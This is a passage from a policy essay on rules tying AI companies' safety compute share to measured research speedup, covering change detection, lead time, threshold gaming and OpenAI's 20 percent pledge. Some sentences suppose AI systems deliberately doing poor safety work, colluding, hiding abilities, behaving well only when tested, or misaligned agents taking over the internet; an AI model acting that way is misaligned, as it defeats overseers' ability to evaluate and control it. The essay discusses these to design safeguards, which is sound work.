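Here z is how far the reading lies above normal and δ is the size of the change the test should detect, both in units of the reading's typical error. Subtracting δ/2 makes the sum drift downwards while nothing has changed, and resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative stops a long quiet period from hiding a new rise. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a chosen level.

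Suppose the normal speedup is 1.5, the typical error is 0.4, and the company wants to catch a rise to 1.9, so δ is 1. The readings are invented, and the rise occurs in month 3.

| Month | Speedup reading | z − ½ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

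With an alarm level of 3.5, the test raises an alarm in month 7. A threshold three errors above normal, at 2.7, would have missed the change. The step rule with its threshold at 2.0 would have switched on in month 4, off in month 5 and on again in month 6.

A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The levels in the next table come from Bourazas, and the delays come from a formula by David Siegmund that Bourazas also gives.

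| Alarm level | Average months between false alarms | Average months to catch the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 2.8 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 3.5 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 4.4 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

Making false alarms 20 times rarer only about doubles the delay. In general, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) reports that the cumulative sum has the smallest worst-case average delay among tests with the same average time between false alarms. It also doesn't need a prior probability for the date of the change, so the company doesn't have to agree on one.

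For AI research, though, even the short delays are long, since seven months is two fifths of Gan's 18-month takeoff period. A factory can reasonably accept slower detection to get only one false alarm in 200 readings, but an AI company that reads its signal once a month should probably accept one every few years to detect changes sooner. More frequent readings would help only if they added new information. Bourazas shows that when the deviations of successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, the average time between false alarms falls from 200 readings to 38. Weekly scores for the same few models would also be correlated.

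The cumulative sum's guarantee of the shortest delay also assumes a sudden change of known size, but AI may speed up research gradually. For very large changes, a plain threshold is slightly faster. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the cumulative sum detects a rise of one typical error in about 10 readings, while the plain threshold takes 44. For a rise three times as large, the cumulative sum takes 2.6 readings and the threshold takes 2.0. According to the chapter, factories often run both tests together. An AI company could do the same, using the cumulative sum to detect slow acceleration and the threshold to detect shocks.

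### Keeping a threshold from flipping

A step rule is least stable when the true speedup is at the threshold, where its decision matters most. If both are 2.0 and measurement errors are independent, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. The safety share then switches between 6 and 30 percent in half of all months, and each switch moves 12,000 research chips. Better measurement doesn't help while the true speedup stays at the threshold, because even a tiny error puts a reading on one side or the other.

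A ramp's share also fluctuates. With a typical error of 0.4, it changes by an average of about 7 points from month to month, compared with 12 for the step. If the company cuts the error to 0.1, the ramp's average change falls below 2 points, while the step's stays at 12.

Hysteresis keeps a step rule from flipping often if the gap between its two thresholds is wide compared with the measurement error. The earlier version switches on at 2.0 and off below 1.7. If the true speedup is 1.85, the share flips about once in 15 months with an error of 0.1. With an error of 0.4, it flips about once in three months, so the gap hardly helps. To make flips as rare as they were with the smaller error, the rule would need a gap of 1.2, such as on at 2.0 and off below 0.8. The speedup is unlikely ever to fall that low, so the higher share would in practice be permanent. A company with such noisy readings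 has to average them first and accept the delay.

A minimum holding period works without a gap. The company might promise to keep the higher share for at least six months after any alarm, which would also give reassigned teams time to finish some work. The drawback is that one bad reading ties up 12,000 chips for six months instead of one. The promise should cover only the higher share, since a minimum period at the lower share would block the response to a real alarm.

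The strictest version is a one-way ratchet, which lets the share rise but never fall. It suits a danger that doesn't recede, and it prevents anyone from arguing the share back down when a product launch is due. But a ratchet responds to the highest reading so far, and with noisy data the highest reading is mostly luck. If the true speedup stays at 1.5 and the typical error is 0.4, a step rule with a ratchet has a 74 percent chance of locking in the 30 percent share within a year. A ratcheted ramp would reach an average of about 20 percent by then, compared with the correct 10.5 percent. A ratchet would also rule out the later fall in the safety share that Gan's baseline favours.

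All three devices slow the rule's correction after a false alarm. That is worthwhile when missed alarms do far more harm than false ones, provided the devices don't also slow the first increase. The textbook chapter describes restarting the cumulative sum at half the alarm level after a company has lowered its share again. If the problem is still there, this cuts the average delay in detecting it from 10.4 readings to 6.4, and it makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

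### When the regulator knows less than the company

So far the company has judged the evidence for itself. A regulator may also not know what the company knows or how the company weighs the risks. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The company can't undo an increase. The company and its regulator both learn from what happens as the company scales up and from evidence that comes in while it waits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to gamble than society would like, because it captures too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm.

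Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is for the regulator to set a maximum scale at each date and adjust it as its evidence changes. The company pays nothing below the limit and may not go above it. The regulator sets the limit by working out what path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

They prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee across everything the company might know and all the preferences the model allows. The simple half of the argument is that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own preferred path, because the company might know nothing extra, and in that case the regulator can't do better than that path. The harder half is that the speed limit never does worse than that path. A company may stay below the limit because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more news. Since the company is keener on risk than society,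 any reason good enough for it to slow down is good enough for society too.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. Under other rules with the same guarantee, the regulator may want to change the terms once the company has acted, and a company that foresees this may choose its actions to influence the new terms. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that rules without such a guarantee can do arbitrarily badly when the company learns in the most unfavourable way.

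The result supports rules that respond to evidence, but it doesn't settle the choice between a gradual response and a sudden one. The limit is sharp at any given moment, but it can move gradually or suddenly depending on the news. It also applies to the scale of the technology, not to the safety share. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to allow for safety research, but they represent it as a chance in each period that a bad technology turns good. That chance is no higher at larger scales, and nobody chooses how much compute to spend on raising it. A company at its limit could therefore give all its spare compute to customers and none to safety research.

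The proof doesn't directly carry over to a safety share, because it relies on scaling being irreversible, and a company can move chips back from safety research next month. By analogy, a regulator might set a minimum safety share that changes with the evidence and let companies exceed it without penalty, so that a company with private bad news could act on it. Like the model, this approach would still not account for rivals who gain when one company slows down, or for errors in measuring how far the technology has gone.

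## Lead time and the speed at which safety work can grow

Even a correct alarm comes too late if the added safety work isn't finished when the danger arrives. A company that raises its safety share has more chips and staff on safety research within days or weeks, but it may wait months for useful results. A rule's lead time is the time between when it calls for more safety work and when the company needs that work. To leave enough lead time, the company has to set its threshold well below the danger level. How far below depends on how long the whole response takes and how fast the signal grows.

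### Where the months go

To respond, the company has to measure the signal, decide what to do, move compute, set up projects with people to review them, and get results. The months in this table are invented.

| Part of the delay | Without AI labour | With AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the signal | 2 | 1.5 |
| Deciding | 1 | 1 |
| Moving compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setting up projects and human review | 1.5 | 1 |
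| Getting results | 4 | 1.5 |
| Total | 9 | 5.5 |

In the example, AI labour cuts the time to get results by more than 60 percent but cuts the total time by only 39 percent. Even if AI systems produced results instantly, the total would still be four months.

Measurement was slow at Anthropic in 2026. METR began work inside the company 90 days before Anthropic filed its determination that it had met the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dates the acceleration from roughly that summer. Companies can shorten measurement somewhat. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which would give a reading before later training ends, but loss doesn't capture what that later training adds. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that each assessment doesn't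 have to start from scratch. Waiting for several readings to rule out noise adds the detection delay calculated earlier.

A rule shortens the decision by settling it in advance. AI labour helps much less with this step, because managers still have to agree to carry the rule out. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists several things AI will probably speed up very little. A single improvement in hardware or physical security can take months or years, and so can a change in an organisation's culture. A safety method that needs a large training run also has to compete with every other team for compute.

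### Setting the threshold

Suppose the signal doubles every d months and the total delay is L months. A signal that now stands at T will stand at T × 2^(L/d) when the results arrive. If the company needs them by the time the signal reaches a danger level X, the highest safe threshold is

T = X × 2^(−L/d)

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task its tested models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company with a three-month delay must set its threshold at 56 percent of the danger level, and one with a six-month delay at 31 percent. If the danger level were an invented figure of 200-hour tasks, those thresholds would be 112 and 63 hours. The nine-month delay in the example requires a threshold of 18 percent, and the 5.5-month delay requires one of 35 percent.

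The length of the tasks a model can handle is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. METR measures task length mainly on software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The danger also depends on what the model tries to do and on the safeguards around it.

The rate at which danger grows may also change. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the monthly hazard doubles about every 3.9 months on average during the first 13 months, but every 1.1 months during the last five. The last two columns of the next table show how low a threshold on the hazard itself would have to be, calculated from Gan's equations. One column sets the danger level at the hazard in month 13.1, and the other sets it at the much higher hazard in month 18.

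| Total delay | Steady doubling every 3.6 months | Gan's hazard, needed by month 13.1 | Gan's hazard, needed by month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 74% | 31% |
| 3 months | 56% | 45% | 9% |
| 6 months | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 11% | 0.9% |

A company that waited until the hazard reached half its final level would have less than a month and a half left, whatever the earlier trend had suggested.

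Errors in the formula's inputs reduce the company's lead time. If the company overestimates the danger level by a factor of two, it loses one doubling time, or 3.6 months. If it assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and the true figure is 2.4, its six-month allowance shrinks to four, and the results arrive two months late. It can guard against either error by lowering the threshold, since each halving adds one doubling time of lead. The drawback is that the company spends longer at the higher share, and the trend is more likely to stall after it has acted. Growth in compute offsets this drawback a little. If research compute doubles every six months, a company that triggers six months early initially moves only half as many chips as it would have moved by waiting.

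A smooth schedule needs the same correction across the whole curve. Suppose a company wants the benefit of a safety share that rises from 6 to 30 percent as task length goes from 50 to 200 hours, by 12 points per doubling. With a six-month delay, it has to start raising the share at 16 hours and finish at 63.

If the doubling time then turns out to be 2.4 months, the smooth schedule is also two months late at every level. The safety work in effect is at most 10 points short of the plan, whereas a step rule would leave the company 24 points short for two months. Both shortfalls total 48 point-months, because the smooth schedule's is smaller but lasts longer. The smooth schedule does less harm if the first missing points matter least, as they do when safety research has diminishing returns. With linear returns and the same danger throughout, both shortfalls would do equal harm.

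### Safety knowledge takes time to build

The time the company needs depends on how much protection it has to build. Gan's paper on risk ceilings and development deadlines calculates this for a regulator who makes two promises. One is to keep the combined hazard from three frontier companies at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. The other is a deadline that lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows it to last at most 30.

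Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month from use alone. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Under the earlier equations for safety research, each halving takes about eight months when safety gets 5 percent of all compute. With all the compute, a halving still takes 2.9 months, because 20 times the share produces knowledge only 2.74 times as fast. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of learning at this maximum speed, calculated from unrounded figures.

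That is less than 30 months, but it leaves no compute for developing the model during those 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of learning at the maximum rate is too short, and no rule can fulfill both promises. The assumed productivity comes from forecasters' judgments, so the 17.2-month minimum is an estimate rather than a measurement.

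A late surge does little in this model because danger grows faster than knowledge. If the company continued its capability research in the last five months and moved every chip that had served customers to safety work, the hazard would, by the same equations, double about every 1.2 months instead of every 1.1. To stay under the ceiling, the company has to build most of its protection earlier or slow its capability research.

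### Learning first, then replaying development

In Gan's solution for keeping both promises, the company puts all its compute into safety research for up to 12 months and holds capability at its starting level. It then follows the full-speed development path, reaching each milestone late by the length of the safety research period.

The second phase takes a smaller share of the company's compute because total compute grows. It quadruples during a full year of learning, so the company can then reproduce its original capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The remaining 87.5 percent is available for safety research or customers.

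| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Loss to customers over five years | Catastrophe probability at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety all spare compute | 69% of assumed | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety 5% | 108% of assumed | 4.7% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give safety 40.1% | 100% of assumed | 4.1% | 8% |

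The policy that gives safety all spare compute has the most room for error, but customers receive nothing until month 30. Returning to a 5 percent safety share after the learning year exceeds the ceiling even at the assumed productivity. Customers lose the least over five years under the 7.5-month policy, although they still lose about half the value of the first two years' services. That policy would also exceed the ceiling if research were even slightly less productive than assumed.

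The plan relies on knowledge from early models to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, a replay that gives safety all spare compute needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

### Why a late pause cannot repair an earlier breach

At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling after 13.1 months. If the company pauses capability research in month 14, the hazard has already been above the ceiling for nearly a month, and no later research can undo that. The model in use also remains dangerous during the pause, because a pause removes only the hazard of training stronger models.

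A pause therefore works only if the hazard stays under the ceiling until the pause begins, the existing model's hazard is under the ceiling while the company learns, and the pause lasts long enough to protect the development that follows. In the baseline, even an immediate pause that moves all capability compute to safety would have to last more than 17 months if the safety share then returned to its usual 5 percent, but the deadline allows only 12 months.

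Apart from the ceiling, late pauses prevent less danger than early ones. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the company then follows its original path. A pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the total risk, even if the company moves all its capability compute to safety. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future danger remains that new knowledge could reduce.

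Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, want most of the slowdown late in the intelligence explosion. They argue that moving too fast is riskier then, and that smarter AI systems make each extra month more useful for alignment and governance. They criticise a constant limit on research compute because most of the time it adds comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low.

Amodei similarly argues that slowing down in 2023 to study models' alignment would have taught researchers little, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

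Gan also tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, and the best start for a 12-month pause is still the first day. If half of early knowledge also loses its value, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the probability by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. Even this later start comes when capability has covered only about 18 percent of its range.

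With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the same assumptions, a company can keep both promises only if its pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge, and a later one begins after a breach. That window of just over two months would be hard to hit with a signal that takes two months to measure.

### What it costs to change course

A company also loses something each time it changes its safety share. Some losses, such as managers' time and the disruption of a new plan, are the same however large the change, which favours rare, large changes. Other losses grow faster than the size of the change, because a small change uses spare capacity while a large one overloads people. These losses favour many small changes.

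Suppose a company wants to raise its safety share by 24 points in n equal moves. Each move has a fixed cost of a, plus b times the square of its size in points. The total cost is

an + b × 24²/n

which is lowest when n is 24√(b/a). With invented values of a = 9 and b = 0.25, the best number of moves is four, each of six points.

| Number of moves | Fixed costs | Costs that grow with size | Total |
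|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 144 | 153 |
| 2 | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| 12 | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| 24 | 216 | 6 | 222 |

With only the fixed cost, a single jump would be cheapest, but with only the growing cost, the company should divide the change as finely as it could. A company that prefers several moves has to start earlier to reach the full share by the same date.

Moving more compute to safety work at once probably adds little to the effort per chip, because Anthropic's filing describes its compute as a fungible pool. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes software that lets it shift work among chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Moving 12,000 chips may therefore take little more effort per chip than moving 1,000. The main obstacle is a disruption that doesn't depend on the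 number of chips moved, since stopping a large training run partway may waste work and upset later plans.

Each project also takes a fixed amount of setup work, since someone has to choose a question, build the test environment and decide how to judge success. The number of reviewers, by contrast, can only grow gradually, because experienced researchers can train a few newcomers while doing their own work, but not a hundred at once. If a company can increase its number of competent reviewers by 15 percent a month, a fivefold increase takes 11.5 months. At 30 percent a month, it still takes about six.

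A company can reduce the total cost by moving these resources at different speeds. It could add reviewers gradually, starting early, prepare projects for them, and move the compute in a few large blocks once people are ready to use it. Under a rule that governs only compute, the company could report the full safety share on the day of the jump while much of the added compute sat idle for lack of good experiments.

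### Whether safety research can absorb a surge

AI agents could remove part of this bottleneck, but they may speed up capability research first. Some forecasters expect most areas of capability research to become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. Capability researchers can often check an idea by seeing whether a score rises or a training run gets cheaper. Alignment theorists have few such tests and depend more on new insights. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to automate capability research, and an AI system with goals of its own might deliberately do poor safety work.

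Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, and that output is proportional to labour. A company that raises its safety share from 6 to 30 percent will then have a ratio of safety to capability output only about a third higher than before AI, because most of the increase in share offsets the slower automation of safety work.

The forecast is a judgment about the average, and the order could differ between kinds of research. Improving pretraining algorithms takes large experiments, so extra AI labour may help less there than in many safety projects, which need less compute. AI agents can also generate many attacks on a monitoring system, and even crude attacks help test it. Safety work of these kinds could absorb a surge of AI labour well before alignment theory could.

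*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for preparing this capacity now. It says that AI systems can already do much of the work that follows a known procedure, but are probably not ready to automate research itself, which includes choosing ideas. The goal is a pipeline that produces better safety work as soon as a company plugs in each new model.

For example, a company may want a trusted model to monitor the actions of a less trusted one. Before a new model is ready, researchers prepare tests for whether it colludes with other models, hides its abilities or shows serious misalignment. They also build procedures for attacking the monitoring system and creating test environments. On the day the model arrives, they run the tests in order. If it passes, or if a model they already trust can monitor it, they use it in the prepared procedures.

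Other tasks scale similarly. Agents could build and maintain a million complex test scenarios, while thousands of others search for weaknesses in a model. Researchers could also train a monitor against an attacking model that keeps improving, and the post suggests that $1 million or more of compute might then bring steady gains. The post also raises the question of which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable improvements. A company that can't answer that question for its own research will struggle to use a large increase in its safety share.

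People can also prepare the work they will later hand to agents. They can write detailed research proposals, especially for projects that many agents can carry out in parallel, and develop measures that an AI system can't easily game. Reviewers will need those measures to find the few results worth a close look among thousands. Anthropic's April demonstration suggests what agents can do with a project prepared this way.

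Some work still has to happen in sequence. If a model can recognise a test and behave well only during it, researchers need a way to detect that ability before they can rely on tests of its alignment. Doubling the number of agents running the alignment tests won't help until that method exists.

Lifland and colleagues propose starting their safety floor with a trial period at around 5 percent of all compute, a share low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. Officials would adjust the arrangement until it produced safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the floor to about 25 percent. Their main concern is whether the compute goes to real safety research, but the trial would also give companies time to develop projects before the increase.

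### The lead a company could spend

A company that has prepared too little can gain time by slowing its capability research if it is far enough ahead of its rivals. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one scenario in which a leading company can use a lead of two to nine months for safety work, and another in which the US government secures one to three years. With strong international cooperation, the time available could be ten years.

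The invented 5.5-month response fits within the upper part of the company's range, while the nine-month response would use all of it. But a company loses its lead only to the extent that it slows down. If it triggers the response early enough, it can carry out most of it while development continues. Taking compute from capability research still causes some delay, although Gan points out that the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives.

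Gan's equations allow a rough check of whether a company's lead is long enough. At the assumed productivity, a company that learns first and then gives safety all its spare compute needs about 4.5 months of learning to meet the ceiling, so a two-month lead is too short for this plan and a nine-month lead is enough. If the added safety research took three months to get going, and knowledge grew at its usual pace until then, the company would need to stop capability research for about six months instead. A company that prepared beforehand would avoid the extra month and a half.

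Productivity matters more than the preparation. If productivity is 69 percent of the assumed value, the plan needs a full year, which is more than Greenblatt expects any single company to have. A government could still secure that much time. Gan reports an estimate by Lifland and colleagues that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier AI stopped improving.

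Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If that were right, a company that needs nine months to respond, as in the example, would have had to start by June 2026 to be ready at the early end of that range, or by December 2026 for the late end.

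## Incentives near a threshold, and whether the rule can be checked

The calculations so far assume that a company reports its signal honestly and moves as much compute as it says. But measuring the speedup requires choosing which models to include, which months to use as the baseline and how to handle missing data. METR's analyses of Anthropic's pace gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so a company could change its reading substantially without making up data. Its incentive to do so depends on how much it gains from a lower reading.

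### What a slightly lower reading is worth

A notch is a threshold in a rule where a tiny increase in the measured quantity sharply raises what the rule requires. In the running example, the step rule has a notch at a speedup of 2.0. A company whose true speedup is exactly 2.0 can report 1.9 and lower its required safety share by 24 percentage points, or 12,000 research chips. Under the ramp, the same understatement lowers it by 1.5 points, or 750 chips.

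Away from the threshold, only the ramp rewards slight underreporting. A company with a true speedup of 1.6 that reports 1.5, or one at 2.5 that reports 2.4, gains nothing under the step rule but lowers its required safety share by 1.5 points under the ramp. This incentive is much weaker than the one the step rule creates at the threshold, but it applies everywhere on the slope.

A small model with invented numbers can compare the two kinds of pressure. Suppose each point of safety share that the company avoids is worth 1 unit to it, and understating the speedup by u costs it 75u² in effort and risk of exposure. Shading a reading slightly is then cheap, and a large distortion is expensive. Under the ramp, the company's net gain is

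15u − 75u²

which is largest at u = 0.1. The company therefore shaves 0.1 off nearly every reading and pays 1.5 points less than it should. Under the step rule, it understates only if that gets it below 2.0, and only if the cost is less than the 24 units it gains. This is true for any speedup from 2.0 to about 2.57. In that whole band, the company reports just under 2.0 and keeps its safety share at 6 percent.

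The next table shows the average points lost to understatement when true speedups are spread evenly from 1.2 to 2.8. The staircase has the four six-point jumps described earlier.

| Rule | Basic case | Understatement four times as costly | Basic case plus a fixed cost of 2 for any understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 8.5 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Staircase | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Ramp | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

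Stricter checking reduces the loss more under the ramp than under the step rule. When understatement becomes four times as costly, the loss falls by almost three quarters under the ramp and by half under the step rule.

The fixed cost might be a researcher's reluctance to sign a false number, or a legal penalty for any misstatement. Under the ramp, a company can gain at most 0.75 units by understating, so a fixed cost of 2 deters understatement at every speedup. Under the step rule, the gain near the threshold is so large that the same cost has little effect. But a fixed cost deters only what people recognise as dishonest. It does little to stop a manager from choosing whichever of two defensible analyses gives the lower number, and on the ramp's slope the manager has a reason to do so every month.

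A company can also stay below a threshold of 2.0 by actually slowing down, for example by automating less of its capability research to hold its speedup at 1.95. A regulator might welcome this. But under a step rule, a company that crosses the threshold has little reason to stop at 2.05, where it bears the whole burden for almost no extra progress. It does better to stay below 2.0 or go well past it.

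### What people do at real cut-offs

Economists have measured this behaviour in tax records. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied Pakistan's income tax, which applied a single rate to a person's whole income and raised that rate at a series of cut-offs. For the self-employed, the rate rose from 7.5 to 10 percent at 400,000 rupees. A person who earned exactly 400,000 kept 370,000 after tax. Someone who earned slightly more owed about 10,000 rupees more in tax, and had to earn about 411,000 to keep the same 370,000.

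Kleven and Waseem fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of reported incomes away from each cut-off and compared it with the distribution near the cut-off. They found a large, sharp excess of taxpayers just below the cut-offs, which economists call bunching, and too few just above.

Kleven and Waseem also looked at the range just above each cut-off, such as 400,000 to 411,000 rupees, where people would have had more money if they had earned less. Nobody who understood the tax and could freely adjust their income should have been there. Yet of the people who would be expected in these ranges if there were no cut-off, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed had not moved. Kleven and Waseem concluded that the response would have been extremely large if nothing had kept people from understanding the tax or adjusting their income, even though their underlying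 sensitivity to tax rates was modest.

An AI company is probably closer to the frictionless case, because it has specialists who know exactly where the threshold is, and 12,000 chips are worth their attention. The difference between the two groups of taxpayers may arise because employers usually report wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people report their own income and have more control over it. A company that calculates its own speedup is more like the self-employed, which is an argument for having outsiders measure it.

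Regulations that begin at a certain size have a similar effect on firms. In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. Unusually many firms had just under 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at 50. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main case, the estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, partly because productive firms stayed too small.

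Some of those firms may have under-reported their size. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises*, found that the number of firms drops much less at the thresholds in payroll records than in tax data. The difference between real and reported bunching is crucial for a safety rule, because a company that slows its research to stay under a threshold at least reduces the pace of progress, while one that only reports a lower number does not.

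Laws on AI already contain cut-offs that could produce bunching. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes in such laws. They propose accounting standards that would leave less room for gaming without discouraging responsible work to reduce risk. Their warning is about what the rules allow and doesn't show that models already bunch just below a cut-off.

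Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway. The tax and employment studies drew on very large populations, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. With one company and one reading a month, no statistician could tell whether the company had measured a speedup of 1.95 honestly or shaded it.

The closest thing to direct evidence from an AI company is an account by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky. The company's old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if a model was found to have crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky has described enormous pressure to find that the models lacked those capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't claim that this pressure had led the company to a wrong conclusion. His account fits the step rule in the model, where a small change in a disputed measurement can trigger a large penalty.

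### The case for a visible line

Thresholds have practical advantages that the model leaves out. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that group's proposals, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) concede that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Little changes between 65 and 66 miles an hour, but governments still set speed limits because a clear line tells people whether a rule applies to them. Arnold and Bernardo think a good threshold is clear, measurable and verifiable, and correlates with the risk the law is meant to reduce.

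A staff member, journalist or judge can understand "30 percent once the speedup reaches 2" without a formula. If a company openly reports a speedup of 2.3 and a safety share of 8 percent, everyone can see the breach. A company whose safety share is 19 percent when the ramp requires 22.5 has also broken the rule, but the press seems unlikely to cover it.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments, and that companies should publicly disclose any breach. They did not agree on what else a company should have to do after a breach. They also saw a risk that companies would underestimate danger, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

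The reply to the defenders is that people also argue about a visible threshold. Arnold and Bernardo themselves complain that debates over AI policy too often get stuck on whether a particular threshold is too burdensome for some group, and they also recommend other tools, including exemptions and tiers of duties. In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, skilled people spent weeks on whether a pace of roughly 1.9 counted as a doubling, when they could have spent some of that time on what the company should do at that pace.

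A ramp leaves more numbers to dispute than a step does, since someone has to choose both ends of the slope as well as the lowest and highest shares, but less is at stake in each dispute. Moving the whole ramp by 0.1 changes the required share by at most 1.5 points, while moving the step's threshold by 0.1 can change it by 24 points. This difference matters whenever officials revise the rule, and Arnold and Bernardo expect fixed thresholds to become obsolete without regular updates. They suggest predictable review dates and a stated purpose that limits what officials may change.

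A threshold on speedup is also harder to apply than the thresholds in compute laws. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post on compute governance, points out that a training run either used a given number of operations or didn't, whereas capability thresholds rely on contested benchmarks. Arnold and Bernardo add that models often differ in compute by factors of ten, so most developers know which side of a threshold they are on. People have to estimate speedup from those same contested benchmarks, and in the running example it ranges only from 1.2 to 2.8. Experts in the survey disagreed even about compute thresholds, which some praised as easy to measure and others criticised as easy to game.

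### OpenAI's 20 percent

Even when a commitment is a simple number, people can spot a breach only if they know what the number measures. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Many people remembered this as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, rather than a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023.

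The July 2023 promise fixed the amount of compute but not the timing. Suppose the company had secured 100 chips by then. Twenty percent over four years could mean 20 chips working on alignment throughout, for a total of 80 chip-years. It could also mean delivering the same total by the end of the four years. If the company's compute doubled every year, it would have 1,600 chips by July 2027 and could deliver all 80 chip-years in the last 18 days. Safety researchers would find these two versions very different, especially since early knowledge protects every later model.

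The promise also did not specify who would get the compute. The announcement presented the new team alongside the 20 percent, and outsiders widely took the compute to be for that team, but the announcement also said that many teams would contribute. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company. The letter described the purpose as AI safety, which is broader than the alignment of superintelligence.

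By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike had resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had at times struggled to get compute. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to 20 percent and the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

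Both accounts could be literally true. The team could have received little compute while OpenAI counted other safety work towards the promise or planned to deliver most of the compute later. Outsiders can't tell without a published account of where the compute went, and on the loosest reading of the promise, nobody could show a breach before the summer of 2027. A pledge this vague would do little to stop a manager who wanted to use the chips for something else.

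### What an auditor has to measure

Compute is at least well suited to auditing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure compute, for example through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts. Auditors have no comparable way to measure how hard a researcher thought about safety. AI-agent labour falls between the two, because agents run on chips and leave records.

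According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see matches the allocation the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. A perfect record of 90,000 chips is of limited use if the company has another 30,000 it didn't disclose.

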